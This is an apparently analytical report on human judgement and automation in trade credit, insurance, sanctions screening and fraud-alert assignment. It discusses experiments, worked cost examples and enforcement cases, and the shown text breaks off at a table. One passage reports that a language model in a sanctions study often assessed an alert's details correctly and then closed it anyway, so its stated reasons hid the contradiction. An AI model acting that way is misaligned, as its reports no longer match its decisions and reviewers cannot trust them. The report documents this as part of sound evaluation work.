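The sample contained 428 parent companies, with more than 1,300 establishments between them, and nearly 500,000 buyers. Costello and colleagues randomly assigned each parent company, with all its establishments, to a treatment group, which got the slider, or a control group. The slider went live on 30 November 2018. Treated suppliers also received an email about it, an invitation to a webinar and a banner on their Credit2B homepage. Neither group knew it was taking part in an experiment.

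The lending data ran from October 2018 to February 2019. Costello and colleagues used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much each group changed:

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (control after − control before)

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a seasonal fall in orders after Christmas. The strictest version of the analysis compared suppliers lending to the same buyer in the same month. If that buyer got into trouble in January, its treated and untreated suppliers all faced the same trouble.

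Credit2B didn't save the slider's movements, so the researchers inferred them from the percentage gap, in either direction, between the recommended line and what the buyer owed. At the start this gap averaged about 51% in both groups. After the launch it grew by 18 percentage points more in the treatment group than in the control group, an increase of more than a third on the starting level. In the strictest version of the analysis, the figure was 13 points.

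The starting gap of 51% probably overstates how much suppliers were already departing from the model's recommendations. Costello and colleagues assume that buyers borrow all they can because the credit is free, but even with free credit, a buyer won't take goods it can't use. If it has a $100,000 line and buys $40,000 of goods, the measured deviation is 60% even if the supplier followed the recommendation exactly. Random assignment protects the comparison between the groups from this problem, but the starting level is a poor guide to how freely suppliers were using their own judgement.

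Treated suppliers made many small reductions and fewer, much larger increases. They also moved credit from the safest buyers towards those with lower scores. There was no detectable change in total credit, but the estimate is consistent with anything from a fall of about 30% to a rise of about 32%, so it is weak evidence that suppliers only moved credit between buyers.

Some of the adjustments appear to reflect private knowledge. Suppliers had recorded a comment about the buyer in the previous year for 18% of loans with large deviations, compared with 6% of those with small ones. The comments included a rumour that a company had fired its entire staff and an email from a struggling buyer promising to pay eventually.

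### Whether the adjusted limits were better

To test the adjustments, Costello and colleagues fixed each buyer's weight in a supplier's portfolio at its December 2018 level and tracked buyers' payments and credit scores in January and February. A supplier did well if it had put more weight on buyers whose payments or credit scores then improved.

For example, suppose one buyer's score rises from 60 to 66 and another's stays at 80. If a supplier has 40% of its credit allocated to the first buyer, its average score rises by 2.4 points. If it had used the slider to raise that share to 60%, the average would have risen by 3.6 points. The 1.2-point difference measures how well the supplier anticipated the improvement.

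The table gives the 2019 draft's estimates of the slider's effect. "Newly late" is the share of credit that went from current to 1 to 30 days overdue. Costello and colleagues call this default, although many of these buyers may have paid a week or two later. The Experian score comes from another credit information company, whose model doesn't use Credit2B's lending data. An asterisk marks estimates statistically significant at the 5% level.

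| Buyers | Deviation from recommended line (points) | Credit newly late (points) | Loans in collection (points) | Experian score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | +13.1* | −13.0* | −0.6* | +2.8* |
| Publicly traded | +20.9 | −1.3 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Private | +12.9* | −16.2* | −0.9* | +3.2* |
| Private, no social media | +19.4* | −17.8* | −0.9* | +3.9* |
| Private, on social media | +7.3 | −4.5 | −0.2 | +1.0 |
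| Newer customers | +23.1* | −12.3* | 0.0 | +1.4 |
| Older customers | +8.5 | −15.2* | −1.4* | +0.8 |
| Fewer suppliers | +12.0 | −5.1 | −0.8* | +0.5 |
| More suppliers | +16.7 | +24.9 | +0.2* | −0.8 |

Suppliers with the slider had less late payment, fewer debts in collection and better credit scores than those without it. The gain came mainly from private companies with no account on Facebook, LinkedIn or Twitter. The slider brought no clear improvement for private companies on social media, although economists have traditionally treated all private companies as opaque because they publish no financial statements. Costello and colleagues suggest that the model already captures what those companies reveal online. Companies without social media made up only about 11% of the loan observations for private buyers, so the suppliers' knowledge helped with a small part of the portfolio.

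These results are good evidence that some suppliers knew something useful, but the effect sizes are less reliable. Collections fell by 0.6 percentage points, which equals the entire share of treated suppliers' portfolios that was in collection at the start. The two figures may use different weights, but it would be surprising if a new button on a website almost eliminated collections in two months.

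For both late payment and the Experian scores, the effect on all buyers also lies outside the range of the subgroup effects. One would expect it to lie between the effect on buyers with fewer suppliers and the effect on those with more. This may not be a mistake, since noisy estimates and differences in which suppliers contributed to each group could explain it. But it is a reason to trust the direction of the overall result more than any particular number in the table.

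Part of the gain may also have little to do with knowledge. Treated suppliers moved credit towards buyers with lower scores, and a company that has just had an unusually bad month will often look better the next. A supplier that raised limits for low-scoring buyers at random might therefore have seen its average score improve. The main calculation doesn't correct for this rebound, but the rebound can't be the full explanation, because late payment appears to have risen among buyers with many suppliers.

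### More risk in exchange for more sales

Costello and colleagues measured competition for a buyer's business by the number of suppliers it had. Where competition was high, the slider seemed to make credit risk worse. Late payment rose by an estimated 25 percentage points, though this was significant only at the 10% level. Slightly more debts also went to collection. The draft also refers to a 1.2-point fall in these buyers' credit scores, as measured by Credit2B. Their Experian scores fell by 0.8 points, too little to rule out chance.

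Treated suppliers meanwhile received more orders. The draft reports a 68% larger increase, but the estimate of 0.679 is in logarithms, which corresponds to about 97%. The estimate is also very imprecise, consistent with anything from 4% to 274%. The order figures include buyers' projections as well as actual orders, and a near doubling of sales would be hard to reconcile with unchanged total credit.

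Costello and colleagues infer from the two findings together that suppliers knowingly took more risk with contested buyers to win their business. This is plausible but unconfirmed, because the order data exist only for each supplier as a whole and don't show whether the extra orders came from contested buyers.

The abstract of the final article, *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020), describes these results differently from the draft. It reports larger falls in credit risk and larger increases in orders, with more pronounced effects for buyers without social media "and in competitive markets". Someone reading only this sentence might conclude that risk fell most where competition was strong, but in the draft it rose there. The abstract also omits the finding that the control group did just as well with most private buyers. It describes the slider as something that "invites"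 suppliers to use more discretion, while the draft uses "allows". The new verb better fits the possibility that suppliers already had discretion and needed encouragement to use it.

### What a late-payment model cannot decide

Even a perfect forecast of late payment would not tell a supplier what limit to set. Let m be the supplier's profit margin as a share of the price, and let q be the probability that the buyer never pays. Each dollar of goods sold on credit earns m if the buyer pays and loses the cost of the goods, 1 − m, if it doesn't. The expected profit is therefore

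(1 − q) × m − q × (1 − m) = m − q

A supplier with a 30% margin should expect to make 15 cents per dollar of sales to a buyer with a 15% chance of not paying, while a supplier with a 10% margin should expect to lose 5 cents. Credit2B gives both suppliers the same score for this buyer, and its formula for the credit line depends on trade volume rather than margin.

Competition changes the calculation further. Let s be the share of the credit that pays for sales the supplier would otherwise have lost, and suppose the buyer would have paid cash for the rest. On those cash sales the supplier gains nothing by offering credit and takes on the risk of non-payment. Offering credit is then worthwhile only if

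q < s × m

If a buyer has few alternatives and refusing credit would lose only 20% of the sales, a supplier with a 30% margin should accept a risk of non-payment of up to 6%. If rivals would take most of the business and the supplier would lose 90% of the sales, it should accept up to 27%. Higher limits for buyers that rivals would also supply can therefore be sensible even when they lead to more bad debt.

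A network trained only to separate late from timely payments doesn't estimate s or m. It doesn't quite estimate q either, because paying late is different from never paying. If a supplier borrows at 8% a year, a $100,000 invoice paid 30 days late costs it about $660. If the buyer never pays that invoice, a supplier with a 30% margin loses goods that cost it $70,000.

The draft's figures suggest that the increase in risk, which looks alarming in the table, could be cheap. For a supplier with $10 million of credit extended to contested buyers, an extra 25% paid 30 days late would cost about $16,000 in interest, and an extra 0.2% in collection would cost at most $20,000. At a 20% margin, extra sales of about $180,000, or 1.8%, would cover both.

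Costello and colleagues conclude that people may balance several aims while a model optimises for one. But software could also make the trade-off if Credit2B trained another model to predict orders and combined the two forecasts. The new model would have to learn how orders respond to credit, and past data are misleading because suppliers tend to give higher limits to buyers they already expect to buy more. Varying some limits at random would give better data. The supplier would still have to decide how much future business is worth.

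People also depart from the model for reasons other than careful calculation. A sales manager with a quarterly target may push for a higher limit and leave the credit department with the bad debt. Costello and colleagues could not observe the incentives of the people who set the limits, so they can't tell from their data whether a departure was a profitable gamble or a response to this kind of pressure.

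### Sutherland's objections

*Technology is changing lending* (Sutherland, 2020), a published discussion of the experiment, points out that deviations rose nearly three times as much for newer customers as for older ones, and seemed larger for publicly traded buyers than for private ones. If the slider worked by letting suppliers use what they had learned about opaque buyers, they should instead have used it most for long-standing private customers.

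*Technology is changing lending* explains the slider's effect as salience, meaning that the slider drew attention to a decision suppliers could already make. Suppliers departed from the recommended line long before they had a slider, and the control group could still do so. A credit manager would already have thought about what she knew of an opaque private customer. The slider, along with the emails and the webinar, may have prompted her to reconsider new and public customers whose recommended lines she would otherwise have accepted.

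The finding about newer customers is the stronger part of the objection. Costello and colleagues reply that suppliers investigate new customers carefully, when the model has few transactions between the two companies to learn from. This is reasonable, but the information would then come from a recent investigation rather than from years of dealing with the customer. The comparison with public buyers is weak evidence because it relies on 1,661 observations, against 1.4 million for private buyers, and the true effect could be anywhere from slightly negative to 47 points.

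The payment results complicate both accounts. Suppliers changed their limits much less for older customers than for newer ones, yet late payment fell by about the same amount in both groups. The fall in collections came entirely from older customers. Knowledge built up over time may have led to fewer but better adjustments, although the difference in late payment between the two groups is not statistically significant in the draft.

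Salience could explain why suppliers acted, but it can't by itself explain why their portfolios improved, because a reminder contains no information about who will pay. If Sutherland is right, the suppliers' knowledge may still have been valuable, but the slider worked by prompting them to use it, not by letting them do something new. A company might then get the same benefit by asking its credit managers, before they accept a recommendation, whether they have relevant information that the model lacks. The benefit might fade as managers got used to the question, and two months of results are too few to show whether it would.

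### Other limits of the experiment

Because control suppliers kept some discretion, the experiment compares more human judgement with less. It has no group that followed the model alone and none that worked without it, so it can't test for complementarity. Costello and colleagues say they weren't trying to test the model against an expert. They did repeat the analysis with suppliers whose average deviation had been under 10%, which probably had the least freedom beforehand, and got similar results.

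The researchers didn't register their analysis in advance, so they chose the subgroups after the experiment. They based the choices on earlier theory and checked them with a machine-learning method that searches for the groups with the largest effects. The method picked out private buyers with at most one social media account and at least four suppliers. The check covered only how far suppliers departed from the recommended credit line, not whether the buyers then paid.

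Costello also disclosed that she serves on Credit2B's advisory board. She had confidential access to the model's inputs and presented the slider to a group of the company's clients. Random assignment limits how far these ties could distort the comparison, and few outsiders could have run the experiment without the company's cooperation. But the ties make replication by independent researchers more valuable, especially for subgroup results that depended on choices made after the experiment.

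### How credit insurers divide the work

The slider let a supplier intervene in any individual case. Credit insurers instead decide in advance which requests reach a person. Atradius, which automates most of its decisions, leaves "complex or nuanced risks" to experienced underwriters, while Allianz Trade automates only certain small, simple approvals. Neither company's account gives the limit size, score or amount of missing data that triggers a referral.

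Small requests are worth automating because mistakes on them cost little. If an underwriter's review costs $50 and a $5,000 limit has a 1% chance of ending in a total loss, even a perfect review saves no more than it costs, on average. For a $500,000 limit with the same risk, it could save an average of $5,000.

The slider experiment suggests referring buyers to underwriters based on how little information is available about them, not just on their size. Human knowledge helped most with private companies that had no social media presence, many of which are presumably small. If an insurer refers cases by size alone, its underwriters will get large companies with extensive files, while the model handles the small buyers on which it has the least data. The large cases may be complex even though they are well documented, but the experiment doesn't show that people weigh a full file better than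 a model does.

An insurer's underwriter also lacks some of what a supplier knows. The supplier may visit the buyer's warehouse or notice that a regular order is late. The law firm Mishcon de Reya explains that policyholders often have a duty to monitor their buyers' financial health and tell the insurer if it deteriorates, and the insurer may then cut the limit. This passes some soft information to the underwriter, but the supplier has a reason to delay reporting bad news because it may lose cover for a valued customer.

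Insurers can make up for some of this with more data. Atradius says its software scans 180,000 news sources and matches reports to buyers, sectors or countries with 95% accuracy. That figure appears to measure how often the software links a story to the right subject, not how well the story predicts non-payment. The monitoring could still pick up warnings that suppliers once heard only as rumours, although small firms that aren't on social media are probably rarely in the news.

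Neither insurer's account shows how losses on automatic approvals compare with losses on similar limits that underwriters approved, or how often the automated systems and underwriters would disagree. Independent researchers would struggle to make the comparison because, as the OECD notes, private firms provide most short-term trade finance and there is little public data on it. The insurers' statements are therefore evidence that automation is fast and widespread, but not that their way of dividing decisions between automated systems and underwriters produces better limits.

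An insurer could test its underwriters' decisions against its model's at fairly low cost. Atradius, for example, could randomly send underwriters 1% of the requests it now handles automatically, about 24,000 a year, without showing them the model's answer. It could record both decisions and later check them against payments wherever it had granted cover.

### Limits in the 2020 shock

The pandemic severely strained credit limits, but it provides almost no evidence about this division of labour. Insurers expected many buyers to fail at once and couldn't estimate how many. According to CIAB, which represents American insurance brokers, insurers had "no choice" but to reduce or cancel limits. Brokers had an interest in winning government support, but the Institute of Export & International Trade's *Insurers call on government to guarantee trade credit insurance* reports a similar warning from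 the Association of British Insurers, which expected cover to shrink severely without state help.

An insurer that cuts limits across a whole industry may be reducing its total exposure because it doubts every forecast. It isn't correcting the model's risk estimate for each buyer. A restaurant supplier with a perfect payment record could lose its limit along with its weaker competitors. Its own suppliers would then have to ship without insurance, ask for cash or stop selling to it. Insurers also earn premiums rather than the profit on the sales they insure, so they have less reason than suppliers to keep a risky limit open.

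Governments intervened to stop this. London Economics' *Evaluation of the Trade Credit Reinsurance (TCR) scheme* (2023), written for the British government, describes the scheme's aim as preventing insurers' "likely withdrawal of cover". Under the terms in the ministerial statement published by Parallel Parliament (2020), the state would reinsure 90% of claims up to £3 billion and all claims between £3 billion and £10 billion. Insurers would therefore have borne at most £300 million of the first £10 billion in claims. The government's page on the *Trade Credit Reinsurance Scheme* (2020) lists Atradius and Euler Hermes (now Allianz Trade) among the participants and records an extension to June 2021.

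Other countries made similar arrangements. Insurance Times reports that the German state took 65% of premiums and covered 90% of claims. According to Clifford Chance's *Trade credit insurance backstop for coronavirus related risk* (2020), Belgium went further by requiring participating insurers to keep the limits they had applied in the twelve months before March 2020.

These schemes make it very hard to judge insurers' decisions by their outcomes. An insurer might have kept a limit in place because an underwriter trusted the buyer, a model scored the buyer well or the state had promised to pay. Where insurers cut limits, the accounts from brokers, lawyers and governments don't record whether a person or a model chose which buyers to cut.

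## Screening trades for sanctions and money laundering

A bank must sometimes refuse to finance a trade even when the documents are perfect and the buyer is creditworthy. Sanctions forbid banks to deal with listed people, companies and ships, and sometimes with particular goods. Separate laws require banks to report trades they suspect of disguising criminal money. An analyst can usually settle a sanctions alert by comparing the customer with a public list, but may never learn whether a suspicion of laundering was right.

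### What a bank screens

Sanctions screening compares text in the bank's records with lists of sanctioned names and places. In the shoe shipment from Indonesia, the most obvious names to check are the manufacturer and the importer. *Sanctions Screening Guidance*, from the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, adds the signatories, the party to notify when the goods arrive, the shipping company, the freight forwarder, the insurer and every bank involved. The London bank would also screen the ship, the ports and the countries along the route, and might compare the goods with lists of prohibited items.

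Trade documents come in many formats, so staff often type the details to be screened into the system by hand. Software that reads scans can do this instead, but somebody has to check that it captured everything, because the system can't flag a name that was never entered.

Checking a ship by name alone is unreliable because owners can rename it and screening systems can miss variations of the name. According to AML Analytics (2026), which sells tests of screening systems, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found controls that missed ships' names written without the expected prefix or format. Such a system might recognise "MV Ocean Star" but not "Ocean Star". A ship's International Maritime Organization (IMO) number stays the same when the ship is renamed, and ICC's *Financial crime risk controls* (2026) recommends requiring it on bills of lading. Analysts also need tracking data,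 because the number doesn't reveal some of the practices that ICC describes, such as moving cargo between ships at sea or manipulating the signal that reports a ship's position.

Some sanctions prohibit only certain dealings with a company, for example in the energy or defence sector. A name match doesn't show whether a sale to that company is lawful, so somebody has to find out what the transaction is for.

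### From alert to decision

An alert means only that two pieces of text look alike. A first reviewer compares other details, such as a birth date or an address, with the sanctions list and closes the alert if they clearly rule out a match. Otherwise the alert goes to a specialist, who may ask the customer for more information, trace a company's owners or look up the ship's movements. Some banks require a second person to approve each decision.

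The specialist then releases the trade or stops it. If it involves a sanctioned party, the bank freezes the money or refuses the transaction, depending on the sanctions, and tells the sanctions authority. If the specialist suspects laundering instead, the bank reports it to the financial intelligence unit. The bank has to check for sanctions before it commits to pay, and the check can be slow. A-Team Insight, a financial technology publication, reports that an FCA review found over a quarter of firms take three to five days to resolve alerts on names. At that speed, an alert on a letter of credit could use up all five banking days the bank has to examine the documents.

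Analysts often clear the same false alert repeatedly, for instance when a regular exporter has nearly the same name as a company on a sanctions list. Banks can put such customers on a "good guys" list, which suppresses later alerts. This saves a lot of work, but it turns one analyst's judgement into a standing rule, which may be wrong once the sanctions list changes.

### Why most alerts are false

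Screening systems use fuzzy matching, which accepts near matches as well as exact ones, because people abbreviate, misspell and transliterate names. One common method counts the letter insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one name into another. Suppose the sanctions list contains "Havin Bank Limited". Turning "Havin Bank Ltd" into the listed name takes four insertions, but "Haven Bank Limited", which may be a different bank, needs only one replacement. A system that tolerates enough variation to catch "Havin Bank Ltd" will therefore also flag "Haven Bank Limited".

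The rarity of true matches makes the problem much worse. Let p be the share of screened names that belong to sanctioned parties, d the share of those that the filter flags, and f the share of innocent names that it flags. Then

share of alerts that are true = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose a bank screens a million names from trade documents in a year, and 20 belong to sanctioned parties. The filter flags all 20, along with 2% of the innocent names. The bank gets about 20,020 alerts, of which about one in a thousand is a true match. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a model that reviews these alerts, because a model that closed every alert would be 99.9% accurate but miss all 20 true matches.

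Suppose a first review costs $20 and first reviewers wrongly close 5% of true matches. The bank considers a model that would close 95% of false alerts before anyone sees them, but also 2% of true matches. The last column of the table is for the case where reviewers with fewer alerts become more careful and wrongly close only 2%.

| | People review every alert | Model closes most alerts | Model closes most, reviewers improve |
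|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts for first reviewers | 20,020 | 1,020 | 1,020 |
| Cost of first review | $400,400 | $20,400 | $20,400 |
| True matches the model misses each year | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| True matches reviewers miss each year | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.39 |
| Total missed each year | 1.00 | 1.38 | 0.79 |

If reviewers don't improve, the model saves $380,000 a year and adds 0.38 missed matches a year, or about one every two and a half years. The model saves money overall only if a missed match costs the bank less than $1 million, including the penalty, the lawyers and the search through old transactions. If a missed match costs $3 million, the bank saves $380,000 a year on reviewers but loses an average of $1.14 million a year to missed matches. The bank may not notice for some time, because the model will miss nothing in about two years out of three.

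Automatic closure reduces missed matches only if it makes reviewers better at the alerts that remain. The model misses a smaller share of true matches than the reviewers do, but its misses add to theirs, and they still miss 5% of the matches that reach them. An improvement is plausible, since reviewers would see a true match about once in 50 alerts instead of once in 1,000. In this example, their miss rate would have to fall from 5% to about 3% just to offset the model's misses.

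### The Federal Reserve study

Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, tested whether large language models could tell similar names apart better than fuzzy matching. Both work at the US Federal Reserve Board, although the paper gives their own views. They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from American sanctions lists and compared each with an identical entry, an unrelated one, a harmless variation and a near miss, making 2,756 comparisons for each model. GPT-4o, which wasn't among the models tested, generated the variations and near misses, and people checked them in small batches.

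The main baseline was strong. It first cleaned up the text, for example by changing "ltd" to "limited", and then chose among several fuzzy matching methods based on the lengths of the names. On average across a range of realistic matching thresholds, the four larger language models produced 92% fewer false positives than this baseline and found about 11% more true matches. If the baseline had found 80 matches out of 100, the models would have found about 89. Four smaller models did equally well on true matches and reduced false positives by 80%.

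The language models' advantage in detection depended on the baseline. They found 40% more matches than the average of four simpler fuzzy methods on uncleaned text, but cleaning the text cut this lead to about 17%. A bank with a crude system could therefore improve detection a good deal by cleaning its text, without using a language model. The models' advantage on false positives was about the same against every baseline.

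The larger language models took about three minutes to make 400 comparisons, while the fuzzy methods took about seven thousandths of a second. Allen and Hatfield therefore propose a cascade in which a program accepts exact matches and pairs with a fuzzy score above 98, rejects pairs scoring below 45, and sends only the rest to a language model. This cut the running time by 45% with almost no change in accuracy, and using only the fastest large model halved the running time again. However, they chose the cut-offs on the same data they used to test the cascade, so it may do slightly worse on new names.

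Language models' slowness is a serious obstacle to screening every payment, but not to reviewing alerts. A larger model, taking just under half a second per alert, could assess all 20,020 alerts in the example above in about two and a half hours. Allen and Hatfield measured running time but not financial cost, and didn't estimate how much manual review the models would save.

Some of the alerts that the test counts as false positives are also debatable. In the data, "Mellot Insurance Corp." is a different company from the sanctioned "Mellat Insurance Company". A clerk could easily type one for the other, and a sanctioned company might change a letter on purpose. A cautious bank would want a person to look at that alert, but the test scored dismissing it as correct.

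The test also left out the names of individuals, and its organisations and addresses came from only ten countries, all of whose main languages use the Roman alphabet. Names from Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi are the most common on the American lists, and they are harder to match because they can be spelled several ways in English. The study is good evidence that language models can improve the filter, but no analyst took part in the comparison, so it can't show whether the models improve people's reviews or can safely replace them.

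### Tests of automatic closure

Banks have the records to measure how often alerts are wrongly closed by automatic systems, but *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026), a public benchmark for matching sanctions records, notes that sanctions data are typically proprietary. For *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026), Huyut, who works for a Turkish bank, instead invented 12,200 customers, using only public sanctions lists. Some were listed people with altered names or slightly wrong birth dates, and the rest were innocent. A fuzzy filter raised the alerts, and three language models decided which to close under a written policy.

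Huyut compared the models with a simple rule that closed an alert only if the birth dates clearly conflicted. The table leaves out the listed people he had mistakenly given conflicting dates. When they were included, the models passed his safety test because the rule appeared to miss about as many listed people as the models did.

| | Innocent customers sent to a specialist (of 1,653) | Listed people wrongly cleared (of 1,097) |
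|---|---|---|
| Birth-date rule | 298 | 0 |
| Gemma | 7 | 17 |
| Qwen | 86 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 206 | 21 |

The rule cleared 82% of the innocent customers without missing a true match, so a bank should judge a model by what it adds to the rule. If the alerts in the earlier example resembled Huyut's, the rule alone would save $328,000. The model, which closes 95% of false alerts, would save only another $52,000 and would cause all of the extra misses. It would be worth using only if a missed match cost less than about $137,000. That threshold was $1 million when the alternative was to review every alert by hand.

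Real alerts may contain fewer clear conflicts than these invented ones. Companies and ships have no birth dates, but registration and IMO numbers could serve the same purpose, which is another reason to include them on trade documents.

The models made different kinds of mistake. DeepSeek treated small slips in a birth date as conflicts, against the policy, and most of Gemma's mistakes came from treating spelling variants as different names. Qwen often assessed the details correctly and then closed the alert anyway. A reviewer who read only its reasons would have seen nothing wrong, but a program could easily catch the contradiction between its assessment and its decision.

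Since the mistakes differed, a second model might catch some of the first one's. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes this approach to finding duplicate entries across watchlists. One model makes the decision, another looks for reasons to doubt it, and a person takes the case if the models disagree. This is a sensible way to choose cases for review, although both models could still make the same mistake.

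Huyut proposes using a rule for dates and a model for names, with people reviewing a sample of the closed alerts. He didn't test this combination, and random samples would rarely reveal a missed match. In the earlier example, 19,000 closed alerts contain an average of 0.4 true matches, so reviewing 1,000 of them each year would find one about every fifty years. A bank would learn much more by planting alerts with misspelled names from the sanctions list and counting how many the model closes. It could test its analysts in the same way. Huyut didn't, so his results don't show whether analysts would have missed more or fewer listed people than the models did.

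Most misses came from the fuzzy filter, which raised no alert for 83 of the 1,200 listed people, so no model or person could review them. That is several times as many as any model wrongly cleared. The filter found only 69% of those with Turkish spellings of Arabic names, such as "Abdurrahman" for "Abd al-Rahman". Filters in actual use seem to have a similar weakness, since A-Team Insight reports that accuracy falls to 75% for name variations.

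### Failures of human review

The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) sets out good and poor practice in British financial firms. K&L Gates' *FCA Identifies Key Compliance Issues in Its Sanctions Systems and Controls Report* (2026) lists slow responses to alerts, inadequate escalation and poor documentation among the common causes of breaches. In 2025, firms took an average of 116 days to report a potential breach after identifying it. The regulator also repeatedly saw firms identify potential breaches before they happened, according to its announcement on Mondo Visione.

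Review can fail badly, as it did at Pakistan's Habib Bank. In 2017, New York's Department of Financial Services fined the bank $225 million, and the bank agreed to give up its New York licence. It had not made the extensive improvements required by an earlier order, according to the department's announcement, reproduced in The Asian Banker's *Department of Financial Services fines Habib Bank and its New York branch*.

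According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the regulator alleged that staff had closed 855 alerts in batches without proper review. The bank's records would have listed these alerts as handled by people, but closing alerts without proper review protects a bank no more than using a model that closes every alert.

The bank's "good guy" list was an even more basic failure. WealthBriefing reports that more than 4,000 transactions escaped screening, apparently because of this list, and that 154 of the list's terms exactly matched entries on the American sanctions list. A computer could have found those matches in seconds. Clifford Chance's *Habib Bank to pay 225m fine and close its New York branch* (2017) reports that at least 13,000 other transactions may have lacked the information needed for screening. Even a careful analyst might have had no name to check in those cases. The fine covered these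 and other failings, so we can't tell how much of it was for the 855 alerts.

Poor records can make it impossible to tell whether review worked. The FCA fined Guaranty Trust Bank (UK) £7.7 million, and Duane Morris, a law firm, reports that 90% of the sanctions alerts the bank resolved had no information explaining the decision. Some of those decisions may have been right, but nobody could check them or safely use them to train a model.

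Reviewers can't assess a case if the screening system never raises an alert. According to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Recent FCA financial crime enforcement actions*, Starling Bank's misconfigured system checked customers against only part of the sanctions list. Global Trade Review's *FCA fires warning over sanctions screening following industry probe* reports that a broken data feed at an unnamed wholesale bank left transactions unscreened for an extended period. Routine monitoring missed the fault, which a later internal review found.

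### Trade-based money laundering

Criminals can also move money through trades in which no name appears on any list. *Trade-Based Money Laundering* (2020) describes the main techniques. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, published it with the Egmont Group, a network of national financial intelligence units.

In false pricing, an exporter might ship goods worth $600,000 and invoice the buyer for $1 million. When the buyer pays, $400,000 of criminal money crosses the border in what looks like an ordinary payment. Underpricing moves value to the buyer, who can resell the goods for more than the invoice price. In a phantom shipment, the buyer pays for goods that don't exist.

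Repeated invoicing uses the same shipment to justify several payments. The price and quantity on each invoice can be correct, and if the criminals use a different bank each time, each bank sees only one payment and one plausible invoice. In remarks at the report's launch, FATF described perishable foods as particularly suitable for this. One likely reason is that nobody can inspect the goods a few months later.

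Ordinary document checks offer limited protection, because a buyer and seller who collude can make their documents match. In one case in *Common techniques of trade-based money laundering*, a British government handbook, the suspects posed as both seller and buyer and created purchase orders and invoices for goods that didn't exist. Banks still tend to see letters of credit as less vulnerable than trades in which the buyer simply pays an invoice, because letters of credit give them more documents to examine.

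### Too few confirmed cases

A 2026 opinion article in the ICC Digital Library claims that AI detects irregular invoices more accurately than fixed rules do, but it gives no measurements. Good measurements would be hard to obtain. FATF and the Egmont Group report relatively few successful investigations worldwide. To convict someone of laundering, prosecutors must prove that the money came from crime and that the defendant knew it. They often charge only the underlying crime, such as drug trafficking or smuggling, so a real laundering scheme may never be labelled as one.

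Suppose a bank has ten confirmed cases and a model flags eight of them. Its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%, so the model could be poor or excellent. Training a model on ten cases is even harder than testing one, because they can't cover many combinations of goods, countries and techniques. They are also the cases that somebody noticed, so a model trained on them may find similar cases and miss whatever earlier investigators missed.

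Invented cases are less useful for testing money laundering detection than for testing sanctions screening. In sanctions screening, a tester can misspell a listed name in a realistic way and know that the model should flag it. An invented laundering scheme tests only whether the model finds schemes that the tester has thought of.

Warning signs can partly replace confirmed cases, but they also produce false alerts. FATF and the Egmont Group give the example of an IT company that suddenly began trading bulk pharmaceuticals. A general trading company may change products just as abruptly for legitimate reasons, so the analyst has to find out why the change happened.

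### What analysts can find out

Enquiries can add to what trade documents show, as in a case from New Zealand. Local fruit exporters received about $1.5 million over 18 months from the Eastern European bank accounts of shell companies (those with little or no real business). The country's financial intelligence unit received reports of suspicious activity. The banks had invoices that appeared to justify the payments, but these described sales of ceramic tiles to a company in Eastern Europe.

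Investigators found that the exporters had really shipped fruit to South-East Asia. The exporters couldn't explain why unrelated companies were paying for it, and the manager who had supposedly signed the invoices didn't work there. The intelligence unit concluded that criminals were probably using dirty money to buy real goods, which they could resell for clean money.

Software could have noticed that a fruit exporter was apparently selling tiles, provided the bank had recorded its line of business. But an investigator had to contact the exporters to learn that they couldn't explain the payments and that the manager didn't exist, because no file contained that information. A bank analyst could ask similar questions, although a complicit customer may lie, and the analyst has to avoid revealing the suspicion.

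Other facts are mostly unavailable to banks. Australian border officers uncovered one suspected scheme by comparing one country's export declarations with another's import declarations, but banks often can't see customs data. They also can't easily judge a price from a vague description of the goods, especially for products with no public market. Each bank also tends to see only part of a scheme. If one becomes suspicious and closes the account, the customer may open another elsewhere.

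## Assigning fraud alerts to analysts

A bank that can't investigate every alert thoroughly has to choose which ones go to a person, and its analysts are good at different things. One may quickly spot a forged bill of lading but struggle to trace who owns a company. A method called learning to defer accounts for these differences by estimating, for each case, whether the model's decision or a particular analyst's would cost the bank less. Researchers have tested it on applications for bank accounts rather than in trade finance, and the closest experiments with real fraud analysts involved online card payments.

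### Costs and workloads

A simpler rule, called rejection learning, assigns analysts the cases the model is least certain about. The assignment is not based on how well the analysts would do on those cases or how much money is at stake in the others.

Learning to defer compares costs instead. Let Mᵢ be the loss if alert i is a fraud and somebody approves it, and let Fᵢ be the loss if it is legitimate and somebody refuses it. The expected cost of giving the alert to decider j, who may be an analyst or the model, is

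cᵢⱼ = P(j approves a fraud) × Mᵢ + P(j refuses a legitimate transaction) × Fᵢ

If analysts had unlimited time, each alert would simply go to the decider with the lowest expected cost. Since they don't, the system has to consider the day's alerts together, using the same kind of programme as for assigning documents to checkers. With xᵢⱼ again equal to 1 if alert i goes to decider j, and Hⱼ as the number of alerts that analyst j can handle, it looks for the assignment that will

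minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

while giving every alert exactly one decider (Σⱼ xᵢⱼ = 1) and no analyst more than Hⱼ alerts (Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ Hⱼ). The difference is that the model is now one of the deciders, with no limit on its workload, and that the system estimates the costs from past decisions.

Suppose a bank with two analysts, Maria and Tom, receives three fraud alerts. For simplicity, assume that a wrong approval costs the same as a wrong refusal. The table shows each decision-maker's chance of a wrong decision, followed by the expected cost.

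| Alert | Cost of a wrong decision | Model | Maria | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice that another bank may have financed | $5,000 | 20%, $1,000 | 2%, $100 | 4%, $200 |
| Supplier's new bank details | $3,000 | 30%, $900 | 10%, $300 | 25%, $750 |
| Small order from a new buyer | $1,000 | 40%, $400 | 30%, $300 | 35%, $350 |

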